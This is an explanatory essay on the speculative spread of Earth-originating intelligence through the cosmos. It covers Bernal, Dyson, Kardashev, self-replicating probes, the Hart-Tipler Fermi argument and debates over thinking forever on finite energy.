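# The spread of intelligence through the universe: how the idea has been argued, from Bernal and Dyson to Lovelock and the present

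## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

The spread of intelligence through the universe is the speculation that, in the very distant future, minds that began on Earth, or machines descended from them, will settle other stars and eventually other galaxies. James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis (that life and its surroundings together regulate the Earth's climate), gave a recent version in his book *Novacene* (2019) and in an extract from it, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020). He suggested that self-designed electronic beings may start a process leading to "an intelligent universe". Lovelock drew on a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, and the physicist J. D. Bernal had published a version of the idea in 1929.

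### Four claims

The idea bundles together four claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. *Expansion is possible.* Known physics allows a civilisation to cross the distances and build something at the other end. Physicists and engineers can test this by calculation.
2. *Expansion is likely.* Some civilisation, ours or another, will actually do it. This depends on motives, on how long civilisations survive, and on what astronomers see (or fail to see) in the sky.
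3. *Expansion would be good.* This is a question in ethics, and the answer may depend on whether the settlers have any experiences at all.
4. *The prospect should change what we do now.* For this to hold, something that people do in the coming years has to alter whether expansion happens, or how it goes.

A person can consistently believe that intelligence could spread through the universe while doubting that it will, that this would be good, or that it should affect what we do now. Suppose an engineer designs a probe that could fly to the Andromeda galaxy, some 2.5 million light years away, and build a settlement there. One colleague agrees that the design is sound but doubts that anyone will pay for a project whose first report would not arrive for five million years. Another thinks that somebody eventually will, because one enthusiastic group is enough, but sees no value in a galaxy full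 of unconscious factories. A third finds the prospect wonderful but keeps working on malaria, because the launch is centuries away and nothing done this decade seems likely to affect it.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) separate what is possible from what is likely. They argue that humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach, and for the calculation they assume that everyone badly wants to. They also say that a society so devoted to one goal is unlikely, and they leave motives to the end.

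Only some of these claims depend on one another. The prospect of expansion can matter for present choices even if expansion would be bad, because a person who expects the settlers to be cruel has as much reason to act now as one who expects them to flourish. But if expansion is impossible, there is nothing to predict or plan for.

Bertolami (2010), in *Cosmological thinking*, rejects the claim that intelligence could spread through the universe. Physics as we know it rules out faster-than-light travel and stable shortcuts such as wormholes, so he concludes that the size of the universe puts "insurmountable obstacles" in the way of exploring on the spot anything past our nearest neighbourhood. Most advocates of expansion accept his premises, but these show only that the journeys would be slow. Concluding that they are impossible requires a further premise, which the advocates deny, that travellers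 must arrive within a lifetime or within the life of something like a human institution.

### Distances, and space that stretches

A light year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across and contains some 250 billion stars. A craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years to cross it. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of ways to look for alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) note that such a craft could have made 4,500 crossings in the 4.5 billion years since the Earth formed.

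The observable universe is everything from which light has had time to reach us. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its radius at 46.4 billion light years and the number of galaxies in it at about 400 billion. The radius is more than 13.8 billion light years, even though the universe is 13.8 billion years old, because space kept expanding while the light travelled.

That stretching sets the outer limit on travel. Gravity holds our galaxy and 54 others together in the Local Group, which does not grow, although the gaps between such groups do. In the late 1990s, astronomers discovered that this growth is speeding up (Davis 2026, *The Expanding Universe*), and they named whatever causes it "dark energy". For journeys through stretching space, cosmologists use comoving distance, which they measure on a grid that stretches along with space, so that distant galaxies keep nearly fixed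 positions on it. Light never slows down, but the squares of the grid get larger, so light crosses fewer of them each year.

Light therefore covers only a finite stretch of the grid, even given unlimited time. Ord notes that, under the standard model, the expansion will eventually double distances every 12 billion years. Suppose light covers a comoving distance D during one doubling period. In the next period every distance is twice as large, so light covers D/2, then D/4, and the sum D + D/2 + D/4 + … never exceeds 2D. (In symbols, the comoving distance is the integral of c dt / a(t), where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space relative to today. If a(t) grows exponentially, the integral converges.) Light cannot reach a galaxy beyond this limit, so no ship can either. Ord calls the region inside the limit the affectable universe, at present a sphere about 16.5 billion light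 years in radius. The matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use are its cosmic endowment.

Many galaxies in telescope pictures already lie past this limit. We see them by light they gave off long ago, and Davis points out that we will never see them as they are today. She also reports hints from supernovae and galaxy maps that dark energy may vary over time. According to Ord's analysis, the limit stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating, and disappears if the acceleration stops for good.

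### Probes, swarms and power levels

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Many authors call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-copying machines. If every probe makes two copies, 38 generations are enough to produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars. Spreading them across the galaxy takes longer. Suppose that probes travel ten light years per hop at a tenth of the speed of light, and that copying takes 500 years, as in Robert Freitas's cautious 1980 design. Each hop then takes 600 years, and 10,000 hops cross the galaxy in six million years. Vidal and colleagues cite longer estimates, from 50 million to a billion years, but these are still much shorter than the galaxy's age of about 13 billion years. An expanding civilisation, whether biological or machine,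 keeps spreading in this way from star to star and galaxy to galaxy at a steady speed. Some authors call such a civilisation "grabby", "loud" or "aggressively expanding".

Settlers need energy, and nearly all of a star's light escapes into empty space. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation would capture most of it. He wrote of a "spherical shell", and critics objected that a solid shell would be unstable. Dyson knew this, and replied that he had in mind a swarm of separate collectors in orbit, now called a Dyson swarm. Whatever the design, the captured energy ends up as waste heat, so the enclosed star would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. Astronomers have searched for such stars.

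The usual yardstick for such projects is the Kardashev scale, after the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 sorted civilisations by the power they command. *Starry Messages* (2010) gives the levels as most authors now use them:

| Type | What the civilisation uses | Power in watts |
|---|---|---|
| I | All the sunlight falling on a planet like Earth | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| II | The whole output of a star like the Sun | about 4 × 10²⁶ |
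| III | All the starlight of a galaxy like ours | about 4 × 10³⁷ |

Kardashev's original paper described Type I as close to the level the Earth had already reached, about 4 × 10¹² watts, according to Nielsen (2014) in *What Kardashev Really Said*. Humanity passed that level decades ago but has only about a ten-thousandth of the power required by the later definition of Type I.

The astronomer Carl Sagan added decimals to the scale. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) gives his formula as K = log₁₀(P / 10 MW) / 10, where P is the civilisation's power supply, and this puts a world that uses 2 × 10¹³ watts at about 0.63. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, however, Sagan sets Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, which raises every value by 0.1 and gives the 0.7 that popular accounts repeat. The difference matters little, because each type has at least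 a billion times the power supply of the one below it.

### The Fermi question

Fermi's question is why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe so old and large. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. If one star in a billion gave rise to an intelligent species, the Milky Way would have had about 250 of them. Many would have had a long head start, since three quarters of the stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to life are older than the Sun, according to work that Vidal and colleagues cite. One such species with self-replicating probes could have reached us long ago.

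The lack of any sign of other civilisations is evidence about whether expansion is likely, but its implications depend on how common civilisations are. If they are common and none has expanded, then something usually stops them, or they usually prefer to stay at home, and we should expect the same of ourselves. If we are the first, or nearly so, the lack of signs is little evidence of what we will do. We may also have missed some signs. Vidal and colleagues object that nobody has searched systematically for probes or traces of past visits, even within the solar system.

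### Putting a value on the far future

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A one per cent chance of saving a thousand lives has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain. When the stakes are cosmic, even a tiny probability can produce a huge expected value. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. At the lower figure, an action that raises the chance of settling all of them by one in a trillion has an expected gain of a billion settled stars. Some people conclude that the far future outweighs almost everything else. Others take it as a sign that the method is unreliable at tiny probabilities, where nobody can tell one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, or from a slight chance of doing harm.

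The sum also depends on the assumption that value adds up across lives. Consider two futures in which everyone now alive has a long and happy life. In the first, nobody has any more children, while in the second, trillions of happy descendants live among the stars. On an aggregative view, which holds that the value of good lives adds up however many there are, the second future is enormously better. On a person-affecting view, we owe our efforts to people who exist or will exist anyway, and the absence of those trillions is no loss to anyone, because a person who never exists cannot be worse off for it.

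An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what Earth-originating intelligence could achieve. A war that killed everyone would count, and so might a permanent dictatorship that kept humanity on Earth. The size of the loss under such a dictatorship depends on what people could otherwise have done and whether it would have been worth doing. Someone who thinks that settling the galaxies is impossible or pointless will still call the dictatorship terrible, but will count only what is lost on Earth.

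### Why machines would make the journey

Most authors expect machines to do the travelling. Ord points out that a craft crossing between groups of galaxies has to survive for millions of years in empty space and still be able to brake and found a settlement when it arrives. He thinks that tough construction, self-repair and spare craft might get a machine through, and that the trip would be particularly hard for "flesh-and-blood humans". Unlike people, who need air and food the whole way, a machine can switch itself off during the trip.

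Armstrong and Sandberg rely heavily on this dormancy. They reason that many ways of reaching even the nearer stars require the probe's contents to stay inert for long periods, and that contents able to do so could probably stay inert on the way to another galaxy. This inference is weaker than it looks, because radiation damage accumulates and nobody has built a machine that runs after a thousand years in storage, let alone a million.

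A self-replicating probe can also be much lighter without a crew. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that a ship carrying human couples, life support, a library and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons. Their own model has a payload of 30 grams, a figure they base on nature, where an acorn of about a gram grows into a large structure that makes more acorns. Payload weight matters because a rocket must carry the fuel it will brake with. They calculate that a fission rocket that stops 30 grams from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tons at launch, roughly a million times its payload. At that ratio, every thousand tons of crewed ship would need a billion tons at launch. A machine avoids this problem only if its payload is tiny. At 500 tons, the weight of Freitas's design and the upper limit Armstrong and Sandberg use, it has no great advantage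 over a crewed ship.

Information can be stored in very little mass. DNA stores close to 10²¹ bits per gram, and Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate of 2.4 × 10²¹ bits for all the data in the human world, so a few grams could hold the plans for a whole industrial base and the software to run it. Unlike a crew, this information can be sent out in thousands of copies, and losing most of them would not matter.

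Relativity offers human travellers one way round the problem of time, because clocks on a very fast ship run slow. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* calculates that a rocket crew could nearly reach some of the most distant accessible galaxies in about 100 years of their own time. To make a million-year flight last only a century for its crew, a ship needs kinetic energy equal to about 10,000 times the energy contained in its own mass. For a ship of a thousand tons, that is a couple of seconds of the Sun's total output, which a Type II civilisation could supply. Braking is much harder, because with Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for an antimatter rocket, the ship would have to set out nearly forty million times heavier than it arrives. Ord adds that the same speed makes every collision with a grain of dust thousands of times more violent.

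These reasons all concern the vehicle and leave open who or what is aboard. A light probe might carry instructions for growing people at its destination, human minds as software, if that is possible, or only its own programs. Writers who expect machines to be our successors, taking over from humanity as the leading intelligence from Earth, are making a larger claim. To support it, they need to explain what happens on Earth before any probe leaves.

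## 1929 to 1979: settling space, and thinking forever on finite energy

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer then in his twenties, gave an early account of what might happen on Earth before anyone left for the stars. He wrote about three obstacles to human progress: the material world, the limits of the body, and confused human desires. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice of the time, called the book "briskly dogmatic".

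### Bernal's globes, and three visionaries

Bernal's case for leaving the Earth starts from wasted sunlight. Only one two-billionth of the energy the Sun gives off reaches the Earth, so people would have to live in space to catch more. He designed a hollow globe ten miles across, which they would build mostly from asteroids. A chlorophyll-like fluid or some electrical device under its thin transparent skin would capture sunlight, and twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants would float about in the middle. When they needed more room, they would build another globe against the outside of the old one and set the new one loose.

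As the globes multiplied, their colonists would compete for sunlight and raw material. Bernal thought that this competition, or the approaching death of the Sun, would eventually drive some colony to another star. The voyage would take hundreds or thousands of years, and only the colonists' remote descendants would complete it. He doubted that humanity would then stop before it had settled "most of the sidereal universe". He thought it would go on to turn the stars into efficient heat engines, which might keep the universe habitable for millions of millions of times longer.

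The globes need air and food only because human bodies do. Bernal therefore expected settlers to replace most of the body with machinery and become small mental units that used very little energy, talked by radio and sensed the world through distant instruments. He wondered whether such closely linked minds would merge into one, but guessed that the distances between them made many separate minds more likely.

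Bernal expected only some people to take this path, perhaps the tenth of the population who were scientists or thought like them. The rest would keep the Earth, which might become "a human zoo" so well run that nobody inside noticed. He gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance", without calculating the figure. He also gave two reasons to doubt the split. Scientific talent comes from the whole of society, and most scientists would be shocked at the thought of abandoning everyone else.

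Bernal's argument is weakest on propulsion. He wrote that speeds close to that of light would be easy to reach, since a ship could simply keep accelerating. But the fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with the speed it has to reach, as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had shown in 1903. Tsiolkovsky gave reasons for thinking that people could leave the Earth, and a way to calculate how much fuel they would need. His pamphlets of the 1920s, on why people should leave, offered a vision instead. They described all matter as capable of feeling, and perfected beings as spreading through the cosmos to rid it of suffering.

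In *Star Maker* (1937), the British novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a galaxy whose inhabitants had surrounded its stars with nets of light traps. He thanked Bernal for some of the book's ideas about artificial planets. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, expected human thought to draw together into a final union that he called the Omega Point. His reason was that life had grown more complex over its history, but a past trend is poor evidence for such a destination. He also expected minds to converge more than to spread out.

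### Dyson in 1960 and Kardashev in 1964

Freeman Dyson, who later credited Stapledon with the idea of light traps, worked out the numbers in a short 1960 paper in *Science*. He put human power use at about 10¹³ watts and the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If industry grew by one per cent a year, it would become a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years, a short time by astronomical standards. He proposed using Jupiter as building material. Taking the planet apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years, and its mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two or three metres thick. The layer would be at roughly the temperature of a cool room, so Dyson wanted astronomers to look for its glow at a wavelength of about ten micrometres.

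Nikolai Kardashev was interested in radio signals, and he based his 1964 scale on power because a transmitter's power determines how far away its signal can be detected. He suggested that two known radio sources, CTA 21 and CTA 102, might be artificial, but CTA 102 turned out to be a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy. He too assumed that energy use would grow by one per cent a year, and calculated that humanity's would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and that of a whole galaxy in 5,800.

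A civilisation cannot expand from one star to a whole galaxy in 2,600 years, because no ship can get more than 2,600 light years from home in that time, a small fraction of the way across the galaxy. Once a civilisation has filled its own system, the speed of its ships limits its growth, so it can't keep growing by a steady percentage. Dyson's figure for a single star does not have this problem, but it depends on growth continuing for thirty centuries, and he gave no strong reason why it should.

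### Dyson's plan for unlimited thought

Stars burn out, so a civilisation that lives on starlight will eventually have to live on stored energy. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asked whether it could do so forever. He assumed that the laws of physics stay fixed and that protons never decay. He considered a universe that expands forever and whose background radiation, the faint heat left over from the Big Bang, cools towards absolute zero. He estimated that the smallest stars in such a universe go cold within 10¹⁴ years, and that most stars have left their galaxies after some 10¹⁹ years.

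A mind that has to stay warm cannot last forever in that universe, because it uses power at a constant rate and a galaxy holds a finite amount of fuel. Dyson therefore assumed that consciousness depends on how matter is arranged and would survive a change of material. He called this a working hypothesis and attributed it to his own optimism. If it is right, life could move into a form suited to the cold, such as a computer or a cloud of charged dust.

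He added a scaling rule. Suppose somebody copies a creature so exactly that every energy in the copy is half the original's, and puts it in surroundings at half the temperature. In quantum mechanics lower energies mean slower change, so the copy does everything at half speed. Dyson supposed that it would feel no different. A creature's own sense of time then depends on its temperature T, and he measured this subjective time as

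u = f ∫ T dt

where f is 1/300 per degree per second. A person at about 300 K (kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero) thus has one "moment of consciousness" each second.

Each moment also produces a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, which Dyson called Q. For a human being, who gives off about 200 watts, Q comes to some 10²³ bits, and for humanity as a whole to 10³³. Getting rid of a given amount of entropy takes energy in proportion to temperature. Since the number of moments per second is also proportional to temperature, the power a creature needs is

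m = k f Q T²

with k as Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At half the temperature a mind thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought costs half as much. If this were the whole story, a mind could simply keep cooling, and its thoughts could add up to infinity while its energy bill stayed finite.

This simple plan fails because of waste heat. Dyson proved that a body at temperature T can radiate at most an amount proportional to T³ and to the number of electrons in it. As a mind cools, the heat it makes falls as T², but the heat it can radiate falls faster, so below a certain temperature it can't get rid of all the heat it makes. For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, his formula puts this limit at about 10⁻²¹ K. A society that can cool no further keeps using energy at the same rate, and eventually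 its store runs out.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The sleepers stop thinking but keep their radiator running, so heat produced while they are awake can also escape while they sleep. If they are awake for a fraction g of the time, their average heat production drops to g times its former level, and the lowest workable temperature drops in the same proportion. They can therefore keep cooling as long as they spend a growing share of their time asleep.

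Dyson let both the temperature T and the waking fraction g fall as t⁻ᵃ, where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thought is proportional to g × T and so falls as t⁻²ᵃ, while power is proportional to g × T² and falls as t⁻³ᵃ. Over endless time, a quantity that falls as t⁻ˢ has a finite total only if s is more than 1. Unlimited thought on limited energy therefore requires 2a to be at most 1 and 3a to be more than 1, so a must be more than 1/3 and at most 1/2. At a = 0.3 the society cools too slowly and needs infinite energy, while at a = 0.6 it cools too fast and has only a finite number of thoughts.

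He worked through the case a = 3/8, where thought slows as t⁻³ᐟ⁴ and power falls as t⁻⁹ᐟ⁸. Starting from 300 K today, with Dyson's round figure of ten billion years for the present age of the universe, the schedule runs like this:

| Age of the universe, compared with today | Temperature | Time awake | Thinking done since today, in years at today's pace | Share of the energy spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
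| 16 times | 106 K | 35% | 40 billion | 29% |
| 10,000 times | 9.5 K | 3.2% | 360 billion | 68% |
| 100 million times | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 4 trillion | 90% |
| 10¹⁶ times | 0.0003 K | 0.0001% | 400 trillion | 99% |

The fourth column grows without limit, and the last never reaches 100 per cent. A society as complex as humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules to last forever. Dyson compared this to eight hours of the Sun's output, but at the Sun's actual power it is a little over four hours.

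A society that thinks forever would also want to remember its past, but a digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up. Dyson proposed storing records in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars, which an observer could measure to more and more decimal places as the universe expanded. He also calculated that two distant societies could exchange an unlimited number of messages using a finite amount of energy. He had not designed hardware for any of this, and claimed only that known physics did not obviously forbid it.

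The scheme does not work in a universe that collapses. The background radiation there heats up, and Dyson found that life cannot speed up enough to fit an infinite amount of thought into the time left. Frank Tipler later disputed this conclusion.

### Alarm clocks and dust clouds

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, two physicists at Case Western Reserve University, accepted the scaling rule for the sake of argument but disputed the rest. They pointed out that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and is subject to the same limits as the society itself. The clock will also eventually break, and nobody will be awake to repair it.

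They also argued that a society gradually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. It will receive only a finite number of background photons over all future time, and once thermal energies are smaller than the gaps between its energy levels, it can hardly radiate. Dyson's formula for shedding heat then no longer applies.

A computer can in principle run almost without giving off heat if every step is reversible. Krauss and Starkman argued that this would not let a mind avoid these problems, because a mind with a finite memory must sometimes erase something to make room, and erasing gives off heat. They also argued that no civilisation can gather an infinite amount of matter or information in an expanding universe. A finite system has a finite number of states, so after long enough it can only repeat itself.

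Dyson was delighted, and wrote that it is "much more fun to be contradicted than to be ignored". After two years of argument by e-mail, he concluded in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001) that both sides could be right. He granted that a digital mind has fixed energy gaps between its states and freezes once the temperature falls far enough below them. His counterexample was the living dust cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, whose grains store information in their positions and movements. Such a cloud spreads out as it cools, and the number of states open to each grain grows with the cloud's size to the power 3/2, so the cloud never runs out of new states and never freezes.

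This answers the objection about energy gaps in principle. It is a weaker answer to the objection about the alarm clock, since dust clouds can presumably fail too. It also requires a cloud that can grow and cool forever, and Dyson did not discuss whether an accelerating universe would allow that.

It would not, if the acceleration is permanent. Every observer in such a universe has a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. This horizon produces faint radiation at a constant temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put that temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K and calculated that the cosmic background radiation will cool to it in about 1.4 trillion years. Nothing can stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration, and Krauss and Starkman explain that the horizon's radiation can't power an engine.

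A permanent minimum temperature means that the energy needed for a thought stops falling. By Dyson's formula, a society like humanity would need at least 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each moment, so the energy that he thought would last forever is enough for about 10⁵⁰ moments. After that, thought ends, whether the minds are analogue or digital. If dark energy fades and the universe's expansion stops accelerating for good, the minimum disappears and the argument about dust clouds matters again.

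### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Even with a floor, a civilisation that wants as much thought as possible from a fixed store of energy seems to have a reason to wait. Sandberg and colleagues based their case on the energy needed to erase a bit. Erasure sets a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. The lost information cannot vanish, so the same amount of disorder has to appear somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T, it carries at least kT ln 2 of energy with it. Rolf Landauer of IBM derived this limit in 1961, and at room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reversible computing avoids most of this energy use, but a computer still has to erase bits to correct its errors.

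The background radiation is now just under 3 K. At the lowest temperature it will eventually reach, a joule would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues note that the Earth's mass, converted to energy at that point, would power more computing than the whole observable universe could power today. They therefore suggest, in answer to Fermi's question, that older civilisations have already spread out, secured their territory and gone to sleep until the universe gets colder. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

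In practice the gain would be much smaller, because a working civilisation warms itself. They calculated that a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, using one watt, would have a temperature of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ K, ten billion billion times the minimum temperature. They thought it might be reasonable to wake after about 270 billion years, at 10⁻⁸ K, when further cooling would no longer reduce errors in memory.

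The sleepers would leave machines on guard, with the number of backups growing slowly so that some had a chance of lasting indefinitely. The same method might help with Dyson's alarm clocks until the matter for backups ran out. The sleepers would have little reason to put out the stars, since a star loses less than a thousandth of its mass by shining. But they might want to stop galaxies from losing gas or colliding, and astronomers could look for signs of that.

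All this assumes that advanced civilisations want to compute as much as possible. Ćirković had earlier conjectured something similar in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, that such civilisations try to maximise their total moments of experience, and called it "highly uncertain".

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) set motives aside and disputed the physics. Charles Bennett had helped found the theory of reversible computing. He and his co-authors accepted Landauer's limit, but argued that the disorder from erased bits can go into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be, not only into the background sky. Today's universe is full of such things.

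An engine running between a hot tank and a cold one can provide the energy to erase bits of memory, and put the resulting disorder into the cold tank, until both tanks are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two tanks were from maximum disorder at the start. Bennett and colleagues call this shortfall negentropy, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the sky. A civilisation that keeps its waste in tanks under its own control therefore loses nothing by starting now.

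Waiting does help once all the tanks are equally warm and only the sky is colder. According to their formula, a tank at 300 K allows about ten times as many erasures under a sky at 0.3 K as under one at 3 K. A civilisation that uses the tank at 3 K, and returns for the rest when the sky has cooled to 0.3 K, ends up with only about a tenth of the erasures it could have had by waiting.

But that stage comes only after the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. Until then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the cooling sky is an extra reason to seize as much of the universe as possible, including the parts that are already cold and inert. Such a civilisation would also want to stop its stars from shining into empty space, but the stars we can see still do.

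## 1975 to 1985: self-replicating probes and the argument from an empty sky

By 1975 astronomers were already drawing conclusions from the lack of evidence for extraterrestrial intelligence. Their best-known argument came to depend on a self-replicating machine that John von Neumann had worked out on paper about 25 years earlier.

### From a theory of copying to a starship

Von Neumann wanted to know how to organise a machine so that it could copy itself. A machine that carries a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan of the plan as well, and so on without end. He avoided this by having the machine both follow the plan and copy it. In the simplest version, as Freitas explains in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), the machine sits on a grid of squares. Its body is a box of 80 by 400 squares, with a tail of coded instructions 150,000 squares long that describes only the box.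 The machine follows the instructions to build a second box from the blank squares around it. Then it copies the tail, square by square, and attaches the copy to the new box. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

A second version was a robot in a stockroom full of parts. A probe arriving at another star would find no stockroom, so it would also have to mine, refine and manufacture everything it needs.

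Von Neumann seems never to have suggested sending self-replicating machines to the stars. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the scientific proposal to Michael Arbib, who in 1974 imagined the machines spreading from their home planet in a growing sphere. He also asked what would happen if they began to mutate. Ronald Bracewell had proposed interstellar probes in 1960, but a civilisation would have had to build every one of them, whereas it would need to build only the first few of Arbib's.

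Robert Freitas produced the first detailed engineering design for a self-replicating probe. He started with Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's Star, six light years away, and enlarged it so that it could stop at its destination and carry a factory. The enlarged probe weighs 10.7 million tons at launch, about 94 per cent of it fuel. It travels at up to 12 per cent of the speed of light and arrives after about 51 years. A "seed" of 443 tons then lands on a small moon of a Jupiter-like planet, where its robots dig and refine ore while balloons in the planet's atmosphere collect fuel. The seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tons over 500 years. The factory then builds one new probe every 500 years, so the first copy is ready about 1,000 years after landing.

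Freitas meant this to show plausibility and said it was not a blueprint. He assumed ore-processing machinery ten times better than that of his day. For the parts of the probe that nobody had designed, he based his estimate of the materials on what American industry consumed in the mid-1970s.

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara. The proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), include a chapter on a self-replicating factory on the Moon. The Moon would be a much easier place to start than another star, because engineers on Earth could correct the factory by radio within seconds and ship it the parts it could not make. A probe at Barnard's Star would wait twelve years for an answer.

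### The argument of Hart and Tipler

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He considered and rejected four explanations that would not require us to be alone: space travel is too hard, extraterrestrials choose not to come, they have not had time, or they came and left. Against the first, he calculated that a fusion ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light and stop again on about nine times its own weight in fuel.

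Hart had people in mind, or something like them. Frank Tipler replaced them with von Neumann's machines in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan edition of a 1980 paper. Their combined argument runs as follows.

1. Any species that can send radio messages between the stars has rockets at least as good as ours, and will soon have computers good enough to run a self-replicating probe.
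2. At least some members of such a species will launch one.
3. The probes will then copy themselves from star to star and fill the galaxy in a small part of its age.
4. No such probes are in the solar system.
5. So no such species arose in our galaxy long enough ago for its probes to get here, and we are very probably alone in it.

Tipler supported the second premise with arguments about cost and motive. He thought three slow probes would make failure very unlikely. Each would cost under a billion dollars, and all three together would cost about a tenth as much as the Apollo programme. He also argued that almost any reason for sending radio messages is a better reason for sending a probe. With a probe, the senders don't have to guess which frequency the inhabitants of another system listen to, and if all else failed, the probe could put a Coca-Cola advertisement a thousand miles wide into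 orbit around their planet.

The third premise rests on the same hop-by-hop sum that gave six million years for crossing the Milky Way. For stars a distance d apart, probes of speed v, a copying time t and a galaxy of width W, the crossing takes

W/v + Wt/d

years, where W/v is the time in flight and Wt/d the time spent copying. With stars five light years apart, the Milky Way is 20,000 hops wide.

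| Probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Flight per hop | Copying per hop | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipler's faster probe | 5% | 100 years | 100 years | 4 million years |
| Freitas's design | 12% | 42 years | 1,000 years | 21 million years |
| Tipler's chemical rocket | 0.03% | 17,000 years | 100 years | 335 million years |

Tipler rounded the last figure to 300 million. Freitas's probes would spend 96 per cent of the crossing time copying themselves, so a faster engine would hardly shorten it. Real routes would zigzag and take longer, but even the slowest crossing here takes less than three per cent of the galaxy's age. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes no faster than Voyager could reach every star within two billion years.

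Some published estimates of how quickly probes could spread are too short to be plausible. Centauri Dreams also reports an estimate by Matloff for probes that cross only when another star drifts within a light year, roughly every 500,000 years. If the number of occupied systems doubles each time, it reaches 68.7 billion in 18 million years. But a star moving past its neighbours at 30 kilometres a second travels only about 1,800 light years in that time, so the probes would run out of new stars long before reaching that number. Like Kardashev's growth forecast, the estimate assumes exponential growth without allowing for the limit set by travel speed.

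Hart used the short crossing time to reject the idea that other civilizations exist but have not had time to reach us. He took two million years as a generous estimate of the time needed to fill the galaxy. The galaxy's age is about 5,000 such periods, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first spacefaring species had appeared within two million years of us. Ćirković has since suggested that gamma-ray bursts may have reset the development of life everywhere, which would make all civilizations roughly the same age. This makes the coincidence less unlikely, but a reset a billion years ago would still leave 500 such periods.

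### Would anyone build them?

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. They thought it "solipsist" to conclude from so little evidence that we are the only technological species. They also argued that his probes were far more dangerous than he allowed, because nothing would naturally stop them from copying themselves. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts the result at some 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, or on the order of a million years, by which time they would have consumed the galaxy and would start consuming each other. Sagan and Newman concluded that no prudent civilisation would build such machines.

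Those figures do not fit Freitas's design. The stars of the Milky Way contain enough matter for about 2 × 10³¹ of his probes, a number reached after 104 doublings, while 10⁴⁷ probes made from the same matter would weigh two milligrams each. Most of that matter is also hydrogen inside stars, where no mining robot can reach it. Still, unlimited copying would eventually use up whatever the probes could reach.

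Tipler had already considered in 1980 that builders might lose control of their probes. The builders could tie the controlling program so closely to the rest that a faulty copy could not reproduce. They could have the probes found colonies, which would destroy any probes that escaped control. Or they could accept the risk, since a probe as intelligent as a person would be a person made of metal, with a claim to freedom. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler added that our biological descendants will also change beyond recognition, so a species that stays at home does not keep control of its future either.

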